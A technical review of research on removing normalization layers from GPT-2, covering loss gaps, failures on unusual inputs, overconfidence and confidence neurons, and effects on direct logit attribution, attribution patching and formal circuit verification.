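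The gap doesn't grow steadily with model size. For FakeLN, it falls from 0.067 in Small to 0.014 in Large, then rises to 0.025 in XL. Heimersheim had worried that normalization might matter more in larger models, but these losses don't suggest this up to 1.5 billion parameters, at least on text that resembles the fine-tuning data.

All-Taper outperforms the vanilla model in GPT-2 Large, by 0.001 on OpenWebText and 0.026 on Pile-filtered. Removing normalization probably didn't improve the model. Fine-tuning had damaged the vanilla Large model on Pile-filtered more than any other size, so it was easy to beat. Kanavalau and colleagues also compared their models with vanilla models published by Baroni and colleagues, which were trained with different code. Differences of one or two hundredths between the methods therefore don't show which one is better.

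For XL, Baroni and colleagues also checked whether the gap could be due to chance in the choice of test text. On 1,000 sequences from Pile-filtered, the LN-free model had a loss of 2.568 (95 percent confidence interval 2.560 to 2.576), and the vanilla model had a loss of 2.540 (2.532 to 2.548). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap between these two models is probably real, although another fine-tuning run could give a somewhat different gap.

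Removing the final normalization layer adds little to the loss. All-Taper's loss is 0.004 to 0.026 higher than Internal-Taper's in Small, Medium and XL, and slightly lower in Large.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Baroni and colleagues created Pile-filtered because some tokens in The Pile had extremely high losses. They compared a million samples from The Pile with OpenWebText, listed the tokens that appeared only in The Pile, and kept 10,000 sequences that contained none of them. These tokens are mostly formatting: tabs, non-breaking spaces, carriage returns and control characters. Some are very common outside OpenWebText, and the tab alone occurs more than four million times in the Pile samples, so the filter excludes a good deal of normal text, especially code.

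On the unfiltered Pile, the FakeLN version of XL has a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original model. But its median loss per token is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The range covering 99.9 percent of tokens extends to about 49, compared with 43 for the original. Three of the 10,000 test sequences cause the high mean. They include a court opinion, a file of Go code and the header of a C++ program.

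The test set has 10.2 million tokens, or about 1,000 per sequence, so these three sequences must have an average loss of more than 400,000 per token to raise the overall mean to 130. In the Go file, the loss first spikes at position 10, where it reaches 51 on a tab after a line break. It falls again for a while, then jumps to about 600,000 in the middle of a line of code and stays in the thousands or higher for the tokens that follow. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, which may be why the failure persists.

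An ordinary GPT-2 can't fail this badly. If $z_y$ is the logit of the actual next token, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

The first term is at least as large as the highest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 10.8 for GPT-2. A loss of 600,000 therefore means that the correct token's logit was about 600,000 below the highest one. In a normal model, the final normalization layer rescales every vector to the same length before applying its gain and bias, so the model's fixed weights limit how far apart the logits can be. An LN-free model divides by a constant instead, so if an unfamiliar token makes the residual stream a thousand times longer than usual, the logits can also become about a thousand times larger.

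The All-Taper version of XL, which also has no normalization, avoids the extreme failure, with a mean loss of 2.650 on the unfiltered Pile. Its fixed-target auxiliary loss might have helped by keeping the last vectors near a set size during training, but Kanavalau and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Even without an explosion, the larger models do worse relative to the vanilla model on the unfiltered text. All-Taper XL is only 0.018 worse than the vanilla model on Pile-filtered but 0.183 worse on the full Pile. For the FakeLN version of Large, the gap grows from 0.009 to 0.127. Internal-Taper Large goes from slightly better than the vanilla model to 0.163 worse, even though it keeps its final normalization layer, so that layer alone doesn't prevent the problem. Small and Medium don't show this pattern. In Small, all three methods do better relative to the vanilla model on the full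 Pile than on the filtered version.

These results suggest that normalization protects a model against unfamiliar inputs. Average loss on familiar text barely measures this protection. A researcher who wants to study code or unusual formatting in an LN-free model would first need to check that the model still works on such text.

### Does more training close the gap?

Baroni and colleagues expected the LN-free models to catch up with further fine-tuning, but the gap to the vanilla models stayed about the same throughout. They conclude that normalization gives a small but lasting benefit that more fine-tuning can't replace. They suspect this is partly because the LN-free models are overconfident.

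The gap may still depend on how the layers are removed. For GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim's best model was 0.034 worse than its control on OpenWebText, while the FakeLN model was 0.067 worse than its own control. Heimersheim removed the layers much more slowly and used no auxiliary loss, and either difference could have affected the gap. Even if further training doesn't close the gap, a gentler removal might have made it smaller.

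Kanavalau and colleagues' small TinyStories models had far more time to adapt, but they still predicted text slightly less accurately than models with normalization. The losses below are averages over six runs with different random seeds (five for the 9-million-parameter All-Taper model).

| Parameters | Normalization kept | Internal-Taper | All-Taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 (+1.5%) | 2.193 (+1.8%) |
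| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 (+1.5%) | 1.787 (+1.8%) |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 (+1.5%) | 1.484 (+1.5%) |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 (+0.7%) | 1.287 (+0.8%) |

The gaps are larger than the usual variation between runs, which was at most about 0.004. They are smallest in the largest model, but that model trained for a million steps and the two smallest for half as many, so the smaller gap could come from size, training time or both. The gaps appeared mainly near the end of training, when the gate reached zero. Training then ended, so these experiments don't show whether the models would eventually have caught up with the normal ones.

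### Is normalization essential?

The evidence supports the narrowed claim in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the GPT-2 models don't need normalization for comparable performance. Different researchers have produced working LN-free models at four sizes, using two removal methods, and most of these models lose only a few hundredths on familiar text. "Comparable" is fair because this gap is much smaller than the difference between one GPT-2 size and the next. But the gap is consistent enough that normalization probably contributes something to the predictions, and the failures on The Pile show that it can matter a great deal for rare inputs.

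It's harder to say whether the claim holds for current models. The largest LN-free model has 1.5 billion parameters, and its architecture dates from 2019. Most of the evidence is also about loss. Heimersheim used a single benchmark, on which GPT-2 Small is barely better than chance. The conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* include an evaluation on standard benchmarks, but GPT-2 models are too weak to be tested on much of what people use language models for today. A small increase in average loss could hide a larger decline in a skill that only a few tokens depend on, such as following a long argument or keeping track of variables in code.

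Fine-tuning can train other parts of the model to compensate for the missing normalization, so a low loss afterward also doesn't show that the original model made no use of it. Heimersheim argues that the good performance of LN-free models makes it less likely that freezing the scale hides important behavior in ordinary models, and takes the relative ease of fine-tuning as a good sign. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the fine-tuned model's weights have changed. Without fine-tuning, replacing every scale with a constant breaks GPT-2, so its original weights clearly depend on the division.

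## What else changes inside the model and in its behavior?

LN-free models predict familiar text almost as well as ordinary ones, but they tend to be overconfident, and they lose GPT-2's unusual treatment of the first token. These changes hint at what the normalization layers do in the original models.

### Confidence and calibration

Researchers usually measure a model's confidence by the entropy of its prediction,

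$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Baroni and colleagues report an average entropy of 2.86 for the original GPT-2 Medium and 2.53 for the LN-free version. The first figure matches an even choice among about 17 tokens, and the second an even choice among about 13.

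A better model should be more certain, so low entropy is a problem only when the model isn't right often enough to justify its confidence. Expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives its top choice a probability of 80 percent but is right only 70 percent of the time, the difference is 0.10. The LN-free Medium model has a calibration error of 0.034. For the original model, the July 2025 version of the paper gives 0.0019, but the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is almost certainly 0.019. On that figure, the LN-free model's error is about 80 percent higher.

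This comparison is with the original GPT-2, so it also includes any effect of fine-tuning. The paper reports no entropy or calibration error for the vanilla Medium model, but it does for XL. The table below shows results on 1,000 sequences from Pile-filtered. The third row is the first minus the second.

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Vanilla | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
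| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

If a model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, its average loss would equal its average entropy, because each token would turn up as often as the model predicted. A loss above the entropy is a sign of overconfidence. By this measure, XL's overconfidence rose by 0.041, but fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.036 of that. The LN-free model even has a slightly higher entropy than the vanilla one. Its calibration error is 0.003 higher, a very small difference but larger than the measurement uncertainty. Baroni and colleagues write that all their LN-free models are significantly overconfident, which fits the Medium results much better than those for XL.

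### Confidence neurons

One likely cause is that removing normalization disables a mechanism that GPT-2 uses to adjust its confidence. Stolfo and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that language models use LN for this purpose, studied a few neurons in the last MLP, known as confidence neurons or entropy neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The vectors of confidence neurons are unusually long, even though training includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do little to reduce the loss. Yet these neurons barely affect which token the model ranks as most likely.

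Baroni and colleagues explain that confidence neurons affect the logits mainly by lengthening the vector that the final normalization layer rescales. These neurons have little direct effect on the logits because they write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero, which form its effective null space.

Suppose the last vector gives three tokens the logits (4, 2, 0), and ignore the layer's bias. A confidence neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the existing one and about 1.73 times as long, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total length doubles, so the final LN halves the logits to (2, 1, 0). The top token's probability drops from 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. In an LN-free model the divisor is constant, so the neuron would leave the logits at (4, 2, 0).

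To find these neurons, Baroni and colleagues follow Stolfo and colleagues in comparing a neuron's output vector $w$ with the unembedding vector $u_j$ of every token:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_j\!\left(\frac{w\cdot u_j}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}\right), \qquad \text{score}(w) = \frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\text{LogitVar}(w)}$$

The variance is small if the neuron changes all the logits by similar amounts. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so such a neuron has little effect on them except through the scale. A high score means the neuron has a long output vector but a small direct influence on the ranking.

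In GPT-2 Medium, the top three are neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 in the original, vanilla and LN-free versions alike. Fine-tuning evidently left their weights mostly intact. To test whether these neurons still have any effect, the researchers used mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the dataset. This keeps the neuron's average contribution but stops it from responding to the text. In the original model, ablating any of the three raised the loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. The effects were much smaller in the vanilla model and disappeared in the LN-free model.

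Ablating all three neurons together in the original model lowered entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only about 0.1 percent, as expected of neurons that control confidence without changing the ranking of tokens. In the LN-free model, the same ablation changed neither. This supports the proposed mechanism well, because the neurons are still present and only the division that made them effective is gone.

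GPT-2 uses normalization to adjust its confidence, at least in the smaller models. This partly answers Heimersheim's question of whether language models use normalization as a step in their computation. An analyst who freezes the final normalization scale would miss this, because the neurons involved appear to do almost nothing when the divisor is constant.

The effect gets weaker in larger models. Baroni and colleagues suggest in their LessWrong post that the null space may be less well defined there, since the unembedding's sensitivity to different directions falls off more gradually. They also report that XL was an exception because ablating its top three neurons made the model more confident rather than less. But ablation made Medium more confident too, so one of the two descriptions must have the direction wrong. They also can't explain why ordinary fine-tuning weakens the neurons. In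 Small and Medium, it slightly shrinks the null space, which might be part of the reason.

Losing these neurons doesn't seem to explain all of the overconfidence. In Medium, ablating the top three lowers the original model's entropy by a little over 3 percent, while the LN-free model's entropy is about 12 percent lower than the original's. Other neurons may have the same effect more weakly, and fine-tuning may account for some of the difference.

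The result for GPT-2 Small is more mixed. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the vanilla model, its entropy roughly matched the LN-free model's, at around 2.785, but its loss still differed by about 0.06, nearly the whole gap between the two models on Pile-filtered. The missing neurons could therefore explain the extra confidence in Small, but they explain almost none of the extra loss. Baroni and colleagues conclude that more complex mechanisms must be involved, and suggest that attention layers and MLPs now receive inputs of more variable size, which may make them worse at conveying uncertainty.

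Other parts of a language model probably contribute to calibration. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) found that after a model's accuracy levels off in the middle layers, its calibration error rises and then falls over the later layers. A change that affects every layer could disturb this process in many places. The conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of the overconfidence as a question for follow-up work.

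### The final layer as an anchor

Kanavalau and colleagues describe another way that removing normalization could lead to overconfidence. They argue that the final normalization layer keeps vectors from growing in length, a role separate from that of the layers inside the blocks. They call this role scale anchoring, and their fixed-target loss is meant to stop the same growth.

Let $h$ be the last residual-stream vector of a token, $z$ the logits computed from it, $y$ the correct next token and $\ell$ the loss. A small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the squared length of $h$ by

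$$\lVert h-\eta\nabla_h\ell\rVert^2-\lVert h\rVert^2 = -2\eta\,\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle+O(\eta^2)$$

The inner product $\langle\nabla_h\ell,h\rangle$ is called the radial component of the gradient. A gradient descent step on $h$ makes the vector longer if this component is negative and shorter if it is positive. Training adjusts the weights that produce $h$ rather than $h$ itself, so the sign describes whether the gradient pushes those weights to lengthen or shorten $h$.

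With a final normalization layer, the radial component is zero for any differentiable loss. The proof uses the fact that, if $\epsilon$ is negligible, normalization gives the same output for $h$ and for $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is any positive number. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (30, 40, 0), for example, both become about (1.04, 1.39, 0). The loss is therefore constant as $\alpha$ changes, and differentiating at $\alpha=1$ gives

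$$0=\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\ell(\alpha h)\Big|_{\alpha=1}=\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle$$

Without the layer, the logits are simply $z=hW_U$, treating $h$ as a row vector, so a vector twice as long gives logits twice as large. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that cross-entropy then pushes the length up whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. Let $m>0$ be its lead over the runner-up. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities $p$ minus 1 at the correct token, which gives

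$$\langle\nabla_h\ell,\,h\rangle=\langle\nabla_z\ell,\,z\rangle=\sum_j p_jz_j-z_y\;\le\;-(1-p_y)\,m\;<\;0$$

The sum is the average of the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The wrong tokens have a combined weight of $1-p_y$, and each of their logits is at least $m$ below $z_y$, so the average is at least $(1-p_y)m$ below $z_y$.

For the logits (4, 2, 0) with the first token correct, the weighted average is 3.70, so the radial component is about −0.30. The bound is −0.27. Doubling the logits to (8, 4, 0) reduces the loss from 0.143 to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. Kanavalau and colleagues call this tendency "logit chasing".

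Their fixed-target loss pushes back. Write $r$ for the RMS of $h$ and $s_{\text{tgt}}$ for the target. Since $r^2=\lVert h\rVert^2/d+\epsilon$, the gradient of $r$ is $h/(dr)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_h\,\lambda(r-s_{\text{tgt}})^2=\frac{2\lambda(r-s_{\text{tgt}})}{d\,r}\,h, \qquad \text{radial component}=\frac{2\lambda(r-s_{\text{tgt}})}{d\,r}\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

The radial component is positive when the vector is too long and negative when it is too short, so each gradient step moves the length toward the target. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the radial component simplifies to $2\lambda r(r-s_{\text{tgt}})$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a target of 10, a vector about 1.5 percent too long cancels the push of −0.30 in the example. The same argument holds for LN after subtracting the mean.

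The experiments on TinyStories fit these predictions. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization layer without adding the fixed-target loss, the logits grew rapidly during training. Adding the loss prevented most of this growth. The gradients inside the blocks also differed clearly between models with and without that layer, and the loss removed most of this difference too.

### How far anchoring explains the overconfidence

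The FakeLN models that Baroni and colleagues tested had no fixed anchor. Their auxiliary loss only makes the tokens similar to each other, so it does not prevent logit chasing. The differences between model sizes also fit this explanation. Medium trained for 312 steps after losing its final normalization layer, while XL trained for only 78 and ended up much less overconfident. But XL also had a lower learning rate and relied less on confidence neurons, so the shorter training may not be the reason.

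A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only tokens that the model already predicts correctly. If the second token were the correct one in the example, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 2.14 to 4.02. GPT-2 often ranks the wrong token first, and those mistakes add more loss as the logits grow. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss is lowest at some finite scale, beyond which larger logits add more loss on wrong predictions than they remove on correct ones. Logits can grow without limit only if the model gets nearly everything right, as it might on a dataset small enough to memorize.

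Logit chasing alone therefore doesn't predict overconfidence on text like the training data, but it could still cause some on other text. If fine-tuning adjusts the scale of the logits to OpenWebText, they may be too large for Pile-filtered, where the model makes different mistakes. Vanilla models can shift in this way too, because the gain of the final layer and the unembedding matrix also control the size of the logits. This may be why XL became more overconfident from fine-tuning alone.

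The auxiliary losses could make it harder for an LN-free model to adjust its confidence from one token to the next. Such a model could in principle learn to lower its confidence by shortening its final vector, which would be simpler than using confidence neurons. But both losses discourage this because they penalize tokens whose vectors differ in length from the rest. The same penalty could protect the model from runaway logits.

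Measuring calibration in the All-Taper versions of GPT-2 could help separate these explanations, because they have no normalization but do have a fixed anchor. If these models were as overconfident as the FakeLN models, a drifting scale could not be the main cause. Kanavalau and colleagues report the models' losses but not their entropy or calibration error.

### The first token

In ordinary GPT-2 models, the residual-stream vector of the first token becomes far longer than those of other tokens. Baroni and colleagues measured this on 1,000 sequences from Pile-filtered. In the original and vanilla versions of Medium, the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 at the attention layer in block 3. In the LN-free version it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout, much like the vectors of other tokens. They found the same sudden growth in block 2 of GPT-2 Small and between blocks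 7 and 13 of XL. In all of these models the vector shrinks again in the last few blocks.

Earlier research links these long vectors to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of a head's attention regardless of what they mean. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to move must still attend somewhere, often to the first token. Baroni and colleagues cite work suggesting that sinks may help the model by limiting how much information the heads mix between tokens, which keeps the tokens' vectors from all becoming alike.

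Attention sinks remain even though the long vectors vanish. Baroni and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention. These make up 55.3 percent of heads in the original Medium model (95 percent confidence interval 53.1 to 58.1) and 45.3 percent in the LN-free model (42.0 to 48.5). The drop is real but small next to the change in vector length. They infer that the model has other ways to favor the first position.

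This is less surprising given how normalization works. In an ordinary GPT-2, the normalization layer before attention divides out the length of the first token's vector, so queries and keys depend only on the vector's direction. A very long vector can help keep that direction stable, because what later layers add is small in comparison. But a shorter vector that points in a suitable direction can attract attention just as well. The first token also has its own position vector, which attention heads can use to identify it.

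In an LN-free model, a vector's length carries through to the attention layer. A vector of length 3,600 would therefore cause the same mismatch that made the first token a problem during LN removal. The fine-tuned model avoids this mismatch because it no longer produces such a long vector.

The auxiliary loss encourages the same change, so it may be partly responsible. However, it measures standard deviations only at the final normalization layer, so it doesn't directly restrict the vectors in earlier blocks. The model could in principle keep the long vector in the middle blocks and shrink it at the end, roughly as the original does. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without the auxiliary loss. The constant divisors are therefore probably the main cause. They published no measurements from those experiments, so the loss may still affect how even the lengths become.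 It could also have contributed to the drop in attention sinks. They give no attention-sink figures for models trained without the loss or for the vanilla model.

An LN-free model is an imperfect stand-in for the GPT-2 model it came from. Baroni and colleagues describe the two models' internals as similar but advise caution in using one to draw conclusions about the other. Caution matters most in research on calibration or the first token, because fine-tuning has changed what is being studied.

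## Does removing normalization make circuit analysis more accurate?

Removing normalization makes direct logit attribution exact and makes some properties of a circuit easier to prove formally. In the one published test, it did not make attribution patching more accurate. These results all describe modified models, and researchers know little about how well findings from such models carry over to the original.

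### Direct logit attribution

To find a component's direct effect, an analyst subtracts its output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$, changes nothing else, and sees how the logits change. DLA estimates this with the scale recorded on the intact stream. Baroni and colleagues write the two quantities as

$$\text{DE}(c)=\text{LN}(r)\,W_U-\text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U, \qquad \text{DLA}(c)=\text{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)\,W_U$$

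where $\text{LN}_{\text{cached}}$ divides by the standard deviation of $r$. DLA is convenient because the same recorded number works for every component, while the direct effect needs a new standard deviation for each one.

The earlier example, in which two components write (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 12), shows how much DLA and the direct effect can differ. Suppose a logit equals the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The second component writes nothing to that coordinate, so its DLA is 0. But subtracting the component raises the logit from 0.40 to 1.04, so its direct effect is 0.40 − 1.04 = −0.64.

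The error has a simple form. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector of a token, $\sigma$ the scale of $r$ and $\sigma'$ the scale of $r-c$, and leave out the mean subtraction and the bias. Then

$$\text{DE}(c)-\text{DLA}(c)=\left(\frac{u\cdot r}{\sigma}-\frac{u\cdot(r-c)}{\sigma'}\right)-\frac{u\cdot c}{\sigma}=u\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)$$

The first factor comes from all the other components. A single attention head usually contributes only a small part of a logit, so a slight change in scale, multiplied by the rest of the logit, can produce an error as large as the head's own contribution.

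In an ordinary model, an analyst also has to choose between DLA values, which add up to the logit, and direct effects, which correctly describe what happens when one component is removed. In the example, the DLA values are 0.40 and 0, which add up to the logit of 0.40, while the direct effects are 0.40 and −0.64, which add up to −0.24. In an LN-free model, the same numbers have both properties.

Baroni and colleagues measured the error in direct logit attribution (DLA) for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from Pile-filtered and looked at the logit of the correct next token. To calculate the error, they divided the average absolute difference between DLA and the direct effect by the average size of the direct effect.

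| GPT-2 Small | Error of DLA | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Vanilla | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| LN-free | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The zero error is expected, because a constant divisor makes $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ equal, and the error formula then gives zero for every component on every input. The measurement mainly confirms that the code removed the last normalization layer.

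The 49 percent is more informative, because it shows how rough a widely used approximation is in a widely studied model. It is unclear whether fine-tuning made the error worse, since the intervals for the original and vanilla models overlap heavily. Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between the error and the direct effect, so multiplying every DLA value by one correction factor wouldn't fix it. However, an average error over all heads doesn't measure how often DLA picks out the wrong heads. The error may matter much less than the figure suggests to a researcher who only wants to find the few heads with the largest effects.

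### Self-repair

Changes in scale also affect ablation experiments, in which researchers remove a component's output or replace it with something uninformative. Later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair, so the component looks less important than it was. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that part of this repair comes from the final normalization layer.

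They ablate one attention head at a time and compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's own contribution. They call this contribution the direct effect, but they calculate it with a frozen scale, so it is what other researchers call DLA. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They first subtract the average logit from every logit, so a shift shared by all tokens doesn't count.

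If nothing downstream responds except the final normalization layer, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the scale so that $S/S'=1.02$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

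The scale tends to shrink because components often write in similar directions. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the lost length. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens to which the head contributed most. The scale shrank on 90.66 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75 percent with its average output, and on all of them with zeros.

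They also examined a head in the last block of the same model. In each Pythia block, the attention layer and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the final normalization layer is the only later component that can respond to the ablation. Replacing the head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

This is relevant to the 49 percent error in GPT-2 Small, because subtracting a head's whole output from the residual stream amounts to replacing it with zeros at the final layer, the kind of ablation that can disturb the normalization scale most. DLA may therefore be more accurate when researchers replace the output with an average or unrelated one instead.

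Rushing and Nanda tentatively attribute 30 percent of self-repair to the normalization scale. They trace another part to a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a further cause, in which one attention layer compensates when another is ablated.

An LN-free model can't repair itself by rescaling, but it could still do so through other mechanisms. No one appears to have published measurements of self-repair in the LN-free GPT-2 models. These would be useful because fine-tuning could have strengthened the other mechanisms, in which case removing LN might reduce self-repair by less than 30 percent.

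### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation matters by copying it from one prompt to another. The researcher runs the model on a "corrupted" prompt, replaces one activation with its value from a "clean" prompt, and measures how far the output moves toward the clean answer. This gives the true effect of the replacement, but each activation needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients:

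$$f(x_{\text{corr}};\,a\leftarrow a_{\text{clean}})-f(x_{\text{corr}})\;\approx\;\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}})$$

Here $f$ is the measured output and $a$ is the activation. The right side assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one, which is exactly true only if everything after the activation is linear.

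Normalization was an obvious possible cause of the errors. It places every vector on a sphere of fixed size, so its gradient is zero along the vector's own direction. If a patch turns (3, 4, 0) into (−3, −4, 0), the whole change lies along that direction and the gradient predicts no effect, but the first coordinate of the normalized vector actually flips from 1.04 to −1.04. The gradient is also inaccurate for less extreme patches. For a patch from (3, 4, 12) to (3, 4, 0), it predicts that the first output rises by 0.34, but the actual rise is 0.64. In a 2023 write-up of attribution patching, Neel Nanda described LN as "a particularly thorny nonlinearity", which Baroni and colleagues quote.

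To test whether normalization was the main reason attribution patching is inaccurate, the researchers compared its results with those of activation patching in the original, vanilla and LN-free versions of GPT-2 Small. They used indirect object identification, a standard task in this field, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They wrote 480 prompts with different names, places and objects, and paired each one with counterparts that covered all possible orders of the names. All prompts had the same length and the same name positions. The researchers patched the whole residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to work especially badly in models with LN.

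For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the vanilla model's, so a positive result would mean that removing normalization had helped. The average over layers was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so if anything the LN-free model did slightly worse. That average is only about one standard error from zero, even if the twelve layers are treated as independent measurements, which they are not. The conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, also reports no improvement.

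Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities must be the main limit on accuracy, and name the softmax and the MLPs. The softmax, which turns a head's attention scores into shares, can make a gradient-based estimate badly wrong when the head attends almost entirely to one token. Suppose a head divides its attention between two names, 99 percent and 1 percent, and a patch reverses the difference between their scores. The first name's share drops to 1 percent, but the gradient predicts a drop to only about 90 percent. The gradient also underestimates the effect of a patch that switches on an inactive MLP neuron, because the gradient through an inactive neuron is close to zero. Attention would be nonlinear even without the softmax, because it multiplies queries by keys, and attention shares by values.

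The choice of task probably matters here. Swapping names likely acts largely by redirecting attention, where the softmax makes a linear estimate less accurate. Patching the whole stream also makes a large change, and linear estimates are least reliable for large changes. Removing normalization might help more with smaller patches, such as the output of one head, or on a task that depends less on attention. It must help with patches made after the last block, because an LN-free model is linear from that point on and the estimate is exact.

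Fine-tuning also complicates the comparison. Without normalization, attention layers and MLPs receive inputs that vary more in size, which could push the softmax and the neurons into ranges where gradients are less reliable. The test can't separate this effect from the benefit of removing LN's own nonlinearity. The results give good reason to doubt that normalization is the main source of error for whole-stream patches on this task, but one task in the smallest GPT-2 isn't enough to draw a conclusion about attribution patching in general.

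### Proving properties of a circuit

Experiments on sample prompts can show that a circuit usually behaves as described, while formal verification aims to prove that it does so in every case in a stated set. To verify a circuit, a researcher writes its arithmetic as equations and inequalities, adds the claim that it violates the property being checked, and runs a solver that either finds values satisfying them all or proves that there are none. If there are none, the property holds. Normalization makes this harder because it adds a square root and a division by a quantity that depends on the input.

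Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed normalization to avoid this problem. Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2 Small that had two other changes to simplify the arithmetic. It used sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax that can give tokens an attention share of exactly zero, and LeakyReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. Somani then fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps while replacing all 25 LN layers one by one with fixed affine maps, and folded the maps into the layers that follow.

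The loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. The gap for the FakeLN version of GPT-2 Small was much larger, at 0.067, but it was measured against a control with the same amount of fine-tuning. Somani compared the model with its source, which did not get the extra 5,000 steps, so 0.0087 may understate how much removing normalization raised the loss. The removal run also used about 1.3 billion tokens, roughly eight times as many as FakeLN used for GPT-2 Small.

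One benefit is an exact formula for how much disturbance a prediction can withstand. In the LN-free model, the logit of token $t$ is $u_t\cdot r+b_t$, where $r$ is the final residual stream. Let $y$ be the circuit's choice among the candidate tokens and $m_{y,t}$ its lead over a competitor $t$. Changing each coordinate of $r$ by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The worst case occurs when every coordinate moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. The choice therefore survives every disturbance smaller than

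$$\rho(x)=\min_{t\neq y}\frac{m_{y,t}(x)}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}$$

If the lead over the only competitor is 0.06 and the two unembedding vectors differ by (0.5, −1, 0.5), whose absolute values sum to 2, the radius is 0.06/2 = 0.03. The formula would generally fail with a final LN. Dividing all the logits by the same number keeps their order, but LN's bias then adds a different fixed amount to each logit, so the order can depend on the scale.

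Removing normalization also makes the solver's problem smaller. In a toy model with about 8,000 parameters, it reduced the number of assertions (separate statements the solver has to handle) from about 113,000 to 66,000 per edge for a circuit with five edges, or connections. The version with normalization used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute that Somani designed to be easier to verify than LN, so the comparison doesn't measure the saving relative to ordinary LN.

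BandNorm also caused incomplete proofs. On each of two tasks, the verifier could not determine whether one retrained toy model was robust for 64 of 128 inputs, while a matching model without normalization passed verification at every tested disturbance size. Neither model changed a decision under these disturbances, so removing BandNorm made robustness provable without necessarily making the model more robust.

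Removing normalization was not enough to find small, exact circuits at GPT-2 scale. Somani searched the LN-free model for circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket, and tested them on 512 new prompts. The quotation circuit had 17 edges and made one mistake. The bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 edges and kept all 144 attention heads. Somani did not run a matching search in the model with LN, so these results don't show whether removing normalization helped.

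To build a circuit that could be verified, Somani then replaced the learned attention patterns of the chosen heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. Further training changed only the weights through which those heads pass on information. The resulting circuit has three edges, which run from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to one programmed head in block 7, and from that head to the logits of the two kinds of quotation mark.

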